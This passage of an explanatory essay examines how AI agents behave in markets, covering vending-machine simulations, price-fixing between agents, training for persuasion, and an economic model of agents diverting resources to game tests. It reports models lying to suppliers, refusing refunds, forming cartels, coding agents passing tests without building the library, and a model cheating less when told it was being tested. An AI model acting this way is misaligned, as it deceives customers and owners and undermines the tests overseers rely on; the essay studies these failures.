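Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for guns and tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with tribes that had them. Trade made the Māori better off at first, but the British used the land to bring in more settlers, and later turned to broken promises, confiscation and war. In 1848 alone, they bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The comparison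 shows that a series of voluntary trades can leave people much less powerful, but not that AI systems would behave like the British, who wanted the land for themselves.

Clarke thinks it is an open question how bad it would be to live with imperfect proxies forever, and compares two cases. American police departments used a system called CompStat to track crime and decide which officers to promote. Cities became much safer at first, but officers then began to leave crimes out of the records. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Academics have to publish many papers to keep their jobs, which leads to some worthless papers, but they still do a lot of important research. A world run on proxies might be more like a university than a corrupt police department. However, Clarke notes that AI systems might lack the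 common sense and ways of catching cheats that human institutions have.

### Paying AI companies for the benefit they deliver

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes how a person's wish for real connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. Each step loses some of what the person wanted. If profit is a poor proxy for what people value because companies earn it from the wrong things, one remedy is to change what they earn it from.

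They propose AI-powered intermediaries that would buy services for large groups of consumers. Maya and 10,000 other students would pay an intermediary instead of the tutoring company. The intermediary would ask them what they hoped to get out of learning Spanish, measure how much the tutor had helped, and pay the company accordingly. A fitness company would earn money when its members stayed healthy and energetic, and would get nothing for memberships that people had forgotten to cancel.

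Part of this is sensible. Maya can't run a year-long study of language tutors, but an intermediary with 10,000 clients can. It could give half of them a tutor immediately and the other half three months later, which would show how much of their progress was due to the tutor. A large group also has more bargaining power than a single customer.

The intermediary would still be using a proxy. Suppose the earlier example includes a third kind of work, *c* hours a week spent helping students speak confidently without the tutor. The students' welfare is now √a + √b + √c, but the intermediary can measure only enjoyment and exam results, so it pays the company in proportion to √a + √b.

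| What the company pursues | Enjoyment (a) | Exam results (b) | Independence (c) | Students' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Measured benefit | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Students' full welfare | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 |

The new measure is much better than subscriptions, but the company still spends no time on independence. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Wang and Huang's general proof that an agent pursuing a limited set of measures must under-invest in whatever those measures leave out. An intermediary could follow Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation and revise the contract each year to cover what students are missing. It could also hold back part of the payment until some students had spent a month in Spain.

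Edelman and colleagues know that measurement is the weak point. They write that the proposal seems to require a description of human flourishing that is robust to manipulation, and they list how to find one as an open question. They hope to record people's values in a more structured way than as preferences or slogans. In one method they describe, an AI system interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to in making it. The participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

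That is encouraging evidence that people would accept such a measure, but not that it would remain accurate when a company earns more by raising it. A tutor that can convince Maya she is fluent can probably also convince her to tell an interviewer that her life has become richer. The method has had little chance to fail in this way, because no company's income depended on the answers.

The intermediaries themselves have had little practical testing. In *Market Intermediaries* (2025), the Meaning Alignment Institute, where several of the same researchers work, announced a 200-person pilot for that summer. In August 2025, it was seeking testers for a social app to use in the research. A pilot of this size could show whether people like the arrangement, but not whether companies would game the measure if it were widely used, because they would have little reason to game one that affected so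 few customers.

Somebody must also pay the intermediary. If its fee is a percentage of the benefit it measures, it and the tutoring company both gain from overstating that benefit, like the factory and its auditors in Christiano's story. A flat fee would remove that incentive, but it would also give the intermediary less reason to measure carefully. Students could leave a bad intermediary for a better one if they could tell the difference, as they probably could with Spanish after a trip to Madrid. With friendship or a meaningful life, telling the difference would require them to make the same judgment they had hired the intermediary to make.

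## How do today's AI agents behave in markets?

People who can't judge what they are buying have to rely on the seller, or the seller's AI agent, to treat them fairly. Researchers have started to test how agents behave in that position by having them run simulated and real shops and trade people's belongings. The agents often got good results for the people they represented, but many current models lied or fixed prices when their instructions mentioned only profit.

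### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, gives an AI model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one year to make money. The model finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, orders drinks and snacks, and stocks the machine. It pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to ask for refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

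In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compares three recent models with earlier ones. Each of the three ran the business alone six times, and then they competed in four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three.

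| Model and developer | Average balance when alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

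Some of the lies were quite sophisticated. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda, and that supplier had refused its request for a lower price. The model then told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and claimed that a previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately.

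Customers also lost out. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. It was right that there was no clear penalty. The models could write to a management address, but every message got the same automatic reply, which said that someone might or might not act on it.

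This is the tutoring company's calculation again, with the expected loss from cheating set close to zero. By keeping customers' money, Opus 5 was serving its owner on the only measure in its instructions, the bank balance. A real owner would probably also want to avoid lawsuits and angry customers, so the balance was a fairly poor proxy for the owner's interests too.

The richest model in the table, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, which lends some support to the view that markets reward honesty. At least in this simulation, a model didn't have to cheat to win. But Astra might have earned even more by lying, and GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, came close to Astra's score at an eighth of the running cost. An owner who looked only at the money would have had little reason to choose Astra over Sol.

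### Price-fixing between agents

Having several sellers protects buyers only if the sellers compete. Suppose two vending machines in a station sell the same soda, which costs each machine's operator $1 a can.

| Prices | Cans each sells per day | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.50 | 50 | $25 |
| Both charge $2.50 | 40 | $60 |
| One charges $2.40, the other $2.50 | 80 and 0 | $112 and $0 |

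If both machines charge $2.50 instead of $1.50, the sellers gain $70 a day between them. The 80 customers who still buy a soda pay $80 more in total, and 20 go without. Each seller is tempted to undercut the other, but will hold back if it expects the other to respond by cutting its price the next day. This is Axelrod's repeated game from the case for software markets, except that here cooperation between the players harms their customers.

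In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices for competing firms over repeated rounds, with access to the results of earlier rounds. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' attempts to avoid setting off a price war.

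Much simpler programs can do the same. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2021 in which programs that learned to set prices by trial and error ended up charging above the competitive level without communicating, though this depended on the timing of their moves and on what they could observe. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. When the models had lasting memory, the firms divided the products between them, again without direct messages. Such cases are difficult for regulators because competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement between firms, and these firms had none.

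In the Arena, the agents can email one another, so the collusion is often explicit. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, June 2026) describes five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 similarly recognised a possible breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed setting minimum prices or splitting up the products.

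Later tests don't show a steady trend among Anthropic's models:

| Model | Setting | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 runs of other business simulations | In 4 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 runs of other business simulations | In 9 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 Arena games | In all 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 Arena games | In none |

These numbers are small. If Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were equally inclined to collude, a gap as large as 4 versus 9 would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The settings and the rivals also differed. But the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is too large to dismiss. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, which suggests that a developer can train a model not to collude, at least in a vending machine simulation.

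Better conduct came with lower profit in two of these cases. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5 when running alone. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved than its predecessors but worse at making money. A developer who looked only at profit would have judged both improvements in conduct to be mistakes. Given GPT-6 Astra's record, though, these two cases don't prove that honesty lowers profit.

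Cartels among agents can also be fragile. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. That makes Opus 5 an untrustworthy partner, but it may have helped its customers, because sellers usually break price agreements by charging less.

Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses depends on how easily someone could detect the act, not how much harm it would do, since quiet price-fixing is harder to spot than outright fraud. One set of tests is weak evidence for such a broad idea. If the idea is right, though, agents will tend to behave worst when buyers and courts are least able to correct them.

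### Training models to win customers

The models in the vending tests had finished training before they dealt with customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of making competition part of the training. They tuned language models to do better with simulated audiences at selling products, winning elections and getting attention on social media, then checked how the models' messages had changed.

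| Setting | What the models gained | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This is the clearest experimental case of an agent improving a proxy at the buyer's expense. The sales agent's principal did better, while customers got less honest descriptions of what they were buying. In the other two settings, some of the harm also spreads to outsiders, because people who never read a false post still live under the government it helped elect.

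El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful, but the deception still rose, which suggests that instructions alone may not prevent it. They can still help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of how AI managers treat AI workers, in which a clear rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. The two findings are compatible if instructions work reasonably well until training starts to reward a model for ignoring them.

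A rise of 188.6% nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but that could mean going from one post in a hundred to about three, or from one in four to nearly three in four. The audiences were also simulated. A simulated customer can't discover that a product doesn't work and demand a refund, so honest marketing had no chance to benefit sellers later. El and Zou therefore measured how competition affects persuasion when nobody ever finds out the truth. This describes some real markets, such as retirement advice, but not others, such as soda.

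### Agents that are losing money

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents behave when their businesses are failing. The researchers built an economy of small firms run by AI agents and connected by a supply chain. Ordinary coordination failures between the agents bankrupted many of the firms. The researchers then gave agents in financial trouble a choice of tools for making the money back, some of them plainly harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. In a third stage, agents with a web browser faced a checkout page that hid the fact that the purchase was illegal. The study covers 58 runs, and the group repeated it in December 2026 with 16 newer models.

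Hollbeck and colleagues report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often, and that agents often relieve the pressure in harmful ways. The people harmed are mostly outsiders, like the couple above Nora's flat, but they stand to lose more than a night's sleep.

The researchers made the harmful options available to the agents, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would go looking for them. Two of the 16 newer models were also altered versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Their results are little evidence of what ordinary customers of an AI company will get, though people who want to break the law can use such models too. The result still matters for the case for software markets, because Miller and Drexler thought of bankruptcy as a harmless way for a market to get rid of useless programs. Bankruptcy is less harmless if an agent can foresee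 it and act to avoid it.

### Agents on both sides of a deal

The most encouraging evidence comes from a market with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week in December 2025. Each person had a budget of $100 and began with an interview of less than ten minutes, in which Claude asked what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled in an office chat channel, and nobody could step in or approve a deal before it was final.

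The agents agreed on 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. People rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but in general the agents found trades that people were happy with and would probably never have arranged themselves, which is the gain that lower transaction costs are supposed to bring.

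The employees didn't know that Anthropic was also testing what happens when some people have better agents. It ran the market four times in parallel and used only one run to settle who actually got what. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each is roughly a fifth of the median price, which was $12.
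- People with Opus completed about two more deals.
- Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65. Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. They rated the fairness of Opus agents' deals at 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If nobody had a real preference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about a third of the time.

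The employees all started with the same amount of money, much as users would in the auction that Tomašev and colleagues proposed, but those with weaker agents still got worse results. They couldn't see this, because they didn't know what prices a better agent would have got. Competition does little to help customers who can't tell that they are losing, because they won't switch. The employees also couldn't make up for a weak agent by giving it better instructions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers had adjusted for the higher initial prices that aggressive sellers asked for.

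Conditions in this market were favorable, since the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, all the agents were versions of Claude, and no company was trying to make money from anyone. Anthropic warns that trading may go less smoothly when agents deal with corporations that have learned to attract or manipulate them.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a little closer to that situation. It is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents search for suitable businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Since the researchers invented the customers and businesses, they could work out how good each purchase was for the customer. The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search system showed them the right businesses. They did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models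 also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as better quality.

In a real market, businesses would soon discover this and spend money on answering quickly. Nora's agent would then book whichever flat's agent replied first. The fault seems fairly easy to repair, for instance by having the agent wait for several offers, and models released since then may not have it. But sellers will keep looking for other weaknesses. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on vertical tacit collusion, in which an online platform and its sellers each learn strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents. These strategies complement each other and harm consumers, even though the platform and the sellers never agreed to collude.

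### Which failures will greater skill cure?

Some failures in these experiments come from a lack of skill and tend to disappear quickly. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's office. It lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Customers benefited at its owner's expense. With newer models and better tools, the shop began to make a profit, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers continued. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

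Agents have improved even faster on the simulated machine. Grok 4.3 finished its year with $35, less than a tenth of what it started with. Grok 4.7, three versions later, finished with $10,537.

The lies to suppliers are a different kind of failure, because only a fairly capable model can tell them well. To invent a believable price list, Opus 5.5 had to guess what a wholesaler would accept and keep price differences of forty cents or so consistent with one another. Organising a cartel also takes skill, because an agent has to work out what its rivals want and when they are likely to cheat. If an agent's instructions reward only profit, a more capable agent can find more ways to profit at somebody else's expense.

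More capable agents don't always behave worse. GPT-6 Astra was the most successful model in the vending test and the most honest of the recent ones. A skilled agent has less need to cheat, since it can also earn money by finding better suppliers and choosing better products. Skill makes an agent better at whatever its training and instructions favour, and developers' choices about training seem to explain more of the differences between models than ability does. GPT-6 Sol lied and GPT-6 Astra didn't, although both came from the same company in the same generation.

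Real customers are also harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses, such as one offering same-day funeral programmes, and sell to the public. By early December 2026, 15 of these businesses had made 12 sales in total, and all were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. For now, people's reluctance to buy protects them from exploitation by such agents better than any rule does, but this protection depends on the agents being bad at business.

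### What a short simulation can't show

Agents in tests increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, while running a simulated vending business for a year, remembered having read the paper that describes the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

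Such suspicion can distort the results in either direction. Fable 5, the earlier model, reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It might treat real customers better, while other models might treat them worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and sometimes added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The task had nothing to do with markets, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if the effect is real, good behaviour in a simulated market will be weaker evidence about newer models than about older ones.

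The simulations also leave out most of the checks that keep human traders honest. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that affect its machine's sales, but not how the machine treated earlier customers. No supplier in these tests sues over an invented quote, and no regulator reads the emails between cartel members. With those checks, Opus 5 might have paid its refunds, but it might also have learned to hide its emails.

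Long periods of time are the hardest thing to simulate. A simulated year of running a vending machine lasts a few thousand messages, and then the next model starts over with $500. None of the agents could grow rich, buy out a rival or spend its profits on lobbying. The shops also didn't run long enough for owners to copy the agents that earned the most and abandon the rest, which is the process Miller and Drexler expected to make software useful to people. El and Zou's training imitates that process on a small scale, and the messages it selected were more persuasive and less honest.

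## Can prices restrain AI agents that pursue their own scores?

The vending agents cheated suppliers and customers to make money for their owners, but an agent can also cheat its owner. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to write a software library, code that other programs can reuse. When the agents could check their work against the tests that decided their score, they passed by putting what the tests required into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

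The owner pays for the computing time used for such tricks. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, calls this diversion in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, meaning an agent's use of its owner's resources for a task the owner did not authorise or want. Pinter built a mathematical model to test whether market prices can limit diversion when owners can't stop it directly. In the model, prices help, but less when diversion by many agents endangers the whole economy.

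### How one agent divides its time

Suppose Omar owns a software company and gives an AI agent 10 hours of computing a day. The agent can spend them writing software or making its work look good on automatic tests. In Pinter's model, it picks the split that maximises

m × Π(A − b) + f(b), where f(b) = ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

- A is the agent's total capacity (10 hours), b is the part it diverts, and a = A − b is the part it uses for real work.
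- Π is the firm's profit from that work, after paying its human workers.
- m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy.
- f(b) is the proxy score, which is worth nothing to Omar. A larger ψ means that the agent cares more about the score, and a larger b₀ means that the reward for extra diversion fades more slowly.

The agent keeps diverting until one more hour of gaming tests is worth exactly as much to it as one more hour of useful work:

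m × Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The marginal profit Πₐ is the extra profit from one more hour of useful work. If ψ = 10, b₀ = 1, m = 1 and Πₐ = 2, then 2 = 10/(1 + b), so b = 4 and the agent diverts 4 hours.

| Situation | m | Πₐ | Hours diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Prices raise marginal profit | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Shared risk lowers m | 0.8 | 2 | 5.25 |
| Both happen | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4 |

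An agent can want a high score and still spend no time gaming it. The first moments of gaming are worth ψ/b₀ = 10 an hour to Omar's agent, so it would work honestly all day if useful work earned at least 10 an hour.

### When agents everywhere divert

One agent is too small to change any wage. If agents at thousands of firms divert more, however, the wage changes, and so does the profit from useful work:

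1. Programmers have less useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer programmers at the old wage.
2. Pinter assumes that the supply of labour is fixed and that everyone finds a job, so the wage falls until firms want to hire them all.
3. Useful AI work is now scarce and the people who complement it are cheap, so another hour of it brings in more profit.
4. The agents care about profit to some extent, so they divert less than they otherwise would.

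Pinter calls this the price-discipline channel. It raises Πₐ from 2 to 2.5 in the table and gives Omar back one of his hours. Output, wages and total profit are still lower than they would be without diversion, and only the profit on the *next* hour of useful work is higher.

Market prices can play a fairly small part in this. In one of Pinter's examples, output is proportional to a^0.2 when labour is fixed. If agents cut their useful work by half, output and wages each fall by 13%, and the marginal profit from useful work rises by 74%. It would rise by 59% even if wages didn't change, because each firm has less useful AI work and the first hours of it are the most valuable. The fall in wages, which is a loss to workers, accounts for only the remaining 15 percentage points.

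The other channel works against the owners. Pinter assumes that diversion can cause a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. An agent might break into other firms' systems, or a fault at one firm might spread through software that many firms share. (As an example of such spreading, Pinter cites research on a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which found network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals.) If X is total diversion, the chance of a common loss is

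q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ is the sensitivity of the risk to diversion. If people keep a fraction ρ of their income after a loss, then m = 1 − q + ρq. A 25% chance of losing four-fifths of everything, for instance, makes m equal to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Useful work now has a lower expected payoff, but an agent that passes a test today gets its score whatever happens later. Omar's agent therefore diverts 5.25 hours instead of 4, which raises the risk further.

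This feedback depends on the agent keeping its score after the disaster. If a common loss reduced the score in the same proportion as profit, ψ would in effect fall from 10 to 8, and the agent would go back to diverting 4 hours. Diversion would still be dangerous, but the danger would no longer lead the agent to divert more hours.

### Good and bad outcomes from the same economy

When the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle in more than one state. If agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep their profits, so useful work is attractive and they divert little. If they expect a lot of diversion, useful work looks pointless and they divert a lot. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria. The chances of a loss shown below come from the formula for q with ξ = 5.

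| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Do small errors in expectations die out? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | Yes |
| 35% | 83% | No |
| 87% | 99% | Yes |

The technology and the agents' goals are the same in every row. In the bottom row, the price system is still in balance, every worker is employed, and every agent responds correctly to prices.

The example is extreme, because a common loss in it destroys 99% of output. Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium whenever

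ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) ÷ [4(1 − γ)] < 1

where γ is the weight of useful AI work in production (0.2 here). The left side is about 1.7 in the example. If a loss destroyed half of output instead of nearly all of it, the left side would be about 0.86 and the bad equilibrium couldn't exist.

### Why firms might install too much AI

So far, Omar has had a fixed 10 hours. Pinter next lets owners choose how much capacity to buy. Omar knows that his agent will waste some of it and allows for that, but he takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given, since his firm is too small to affect either. When every owner reasons this way, they overlook three costs:

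- Extra useful work makes firms compete for programmers. Wages rise, marginal profit falls, and agents everywhere divert more.
- Extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which makes useful work less attractive to agents.
- The common loss itself becomes more likely, and everyone bears it.

In Pinter's numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity. The last bit of it reduces human welfare by 0.200 per unit and benefits society by only 0.141. Welfare would be highest at 0.86 units, so firms install about a sixth too much. Each owner could be investing sensibly and still be worse off than if all of them had installed a little less.

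This conclusion assumes a single industry. Pinter also describes an economy that combines software with consumer devices to make a final product. More AI capacity in the device industry means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful software work becomes more profitable, so the software agents divert less from it. Here, price discipline works through the prices of goods as well as wages.

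| | Software | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity installed | 0.682 | 0.414 |
| Share of it diverted | 61% | 0.25% |
| Effect of one more unit of capacity on total diversion | +0.634 | −0.021 |
| Effect of one more unit of capacity on welfare | −0.066 | +0.011 |

The market has installed too much AI in software and too little in devices. About 94% of the gain from installing more AI in devices comes from the price effect, and hardly any comes from the lower risk of a common loss. These effects are rates for very small changes.

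The reversal is real but sensitive to the model's assumptions. Pinter tried 27 combinations of how strongly the two kinds of agent pursue their scores, and a small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. But in all of these cases the device agents run out of worthwhile ways to game their tests almost at once, because the reward for further diversion halves after they have diverted 0.0001 units. When Pinter raised that figure to 0.03, expanding devices lowered welfare. The reversal also disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, because a shortage of software then hardly raises its price.

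### Charges on AI capacity

A government could charge firms for the AI capacity they install and return the money to households. This charge would be cruder than the $15 charge on Carla's drone flight, which equalled the harm, because the government can see how much computing Omar has bought but not how his agent uses it. The owner of an honest agent would therefore pay the same rate per unit as the owner of a dishonest one.

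In the two-industry example, a small charge on software capacity raises welfare, but a small charge on device capacity lowers it. Charging both at the same rate still raises welfare in all 27 combinations, because the gain from having less AI in software outweighs the loss in devices. A uniform charge therefore looks safer than a targeted one for a government that doesn't know which industry is which.

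The benefits are tiny, though. Pinter also tested a larger uniform charge, equal to a tenth of the average cost of installing another unit. It cut the chance of a common loss from 2.07% to 2.00%, and the overall gain was worth as much to people as 0.047% more consumption. These figures come from an invented economy, and Pinter writes that setting real rates for each industry would require precise measurements that nobody has made.

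### Paying for better checks

Owners can also try to weaken an agent's incentive to pursue its own score. Omar might pay for hidden tests that catch code which only appears to work. In Pinter's model, such verification lowers ψ. If ψ falls from 10 to 8 while marginal profit stays at 2, Omar's agent diverts 3 hours instead of 4.

In the model, firms may spend either too much or too little on checks. When all firms check more, there is more useful AI work, wages rise, and each firm gains less than it expected. If there were no risk of a common loss, firms would spend slightly too much on checks. With that risk, each firm's checks also protect everybody else, so firms may instead spend too little.

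Pinter's result is clearer for moving money from capacity to checks. Suppose firms have already chosen the mix that suits them best, and then they all buy a little less computing and spend the savings on verification. Better checks make up for the smaller capacity, so useful work stays about the same and the whole reduction comes out of diversion. A common loss becomes less likely, which draws agents back towards useful work. People gain even in an industry like devices, where more AI capacity would have been good on its own. This is probably the paper's most useful policy result because the government doesn't need to know which industry it is dealing with, although firms do have to act together.

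The result relies on the model's assumption that the first bit of verification costs almost nothing, so an owner whose agent diverts will always want some. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are much more pessimistic. They argue that computing power keeps making it cheaper to automate work, but the cost of verifying that work can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, it becomes rational for a firm to use agents it hasn't checked, since the firm keeps the gains and others share the risk. They also warn against having AI systems do the checking, because systems with the same blind spots will approve each other's mistakes.

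Checks can also fail when passing them becomes the agent's goal. Ma and colleagues found that coding agents built too little of the library when they had no access to the tests, and built to pass the tests when they did. If Omar's agent can work out what his hidden tests check, paying for more of them may do little to lower ψ.

### Asking AI models how bad it could get

Nobody has measured ψ or ξ in a real economy, so Pinter asked four AI models (recent versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) for plausible values, three times each, and told them to imagine 10,000 identical software firms over one year and answer three questions.

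| Question | Range of the 12 central answers |
|---|---|
| How much capacity would agents divert if there were no risk of a common loss? | 1% to 6.5% |
| How likely would a common loss be if agents diverted 10%? | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| What share of income would people keep after one? | 80% to 90% |

With these answers, the model always has a single equilibrium. In it, agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

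These results are hardly evidence that diversion would be low. They show low diversion mostly because the AI models guessed that it would be low when they answered the first question. Pinter's equations add only that, if those guesses are right, shared risk won't make things much worse. The AI models also used different definitions of diversion. For some it meant agents manipulating tests inside a firm, and for others it meant agents interfering with shared systems. The models were also trained on much of the same text, so twelve similar answers are much weaker evidence than twelve independent measurements.

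Some of the AI models' answers were much more pessimistic. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply chances of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also produced three equilibria by combining values that one response had treated as possible, although no AI model proposed that combination. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the paper's model from data on how agents respond to prices and to firms' reward rules.

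### What the restraint depends on

Prices can restrain an agent only to the extent that it cares about profit. Pinter gives profit its full weight in the agent's objective, and suggests that an agent might care about profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing. If Omar's agent gave profit half that weight, the condition would become 0.5 × 2 = 10/(1 + b), and the agent would divert 9 hours instead of 4. If it gave profit no weight, it would divert all 10 hours, whatever happened to wages. Prices therefore do least to restrain the agents that people have most reason to fear. Pinter also holds the agent's objective fixed, whereas in some other models competition gradually changes what agents pursue.

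An agent that pursues only profit isn't safe either. In Pinter's terms, the vending agents' lies and price-fixing weren't diversion, because they made money for the owner. The same is true of flattery that gets a tutoring company's students to renew. Price discipline can align an agent's behaviour more closely with its owner's profit, but it doesn't narrow the gap between profit and what people value.

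The model also requires owners to know their agents' objectives. Omar can't dictate how his agent uses its hours, but he can predict how many it will divert because he knows its objectives. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that this knowledge may be impossible. If an agent represents the world in ways that don't translate into human concepts, people can't fully specify its objectives or verify them from outside, and misalignment becomes undetectable. That would undermine Omar's investment decision, and it could also weaken price discipline. Wages fall in the model because firms see that they have received less useful AI work and adjust their hiring. If a firm mistakes a throwaway demo for a finished library, it will keep hiring programmers at the old wage.

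Pinter assumes that useful AI work and human labour are complements, so that each makes the other more productive. This assumption matters less than it seems to. If AI simply replaced programmers, agents would still have a reason to return to useful work, as long as firms couldn't expand forever at the same cost. When agents did less useful work, firms would need more people, wages would rise, and AI work that saved those wages would become more profitable. If AI and labour were complements, wages would fall instead.

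The fixed supply of labour matters more. If programmers respond to lower pay by leaving for other work, wages fall less, and AI work gains less from cheap labour. In the extreme case, described above, the wage doesn't move at all, and halving useful work raises marginal profit by 59% instead of 74%.

### If human labour stops mattering

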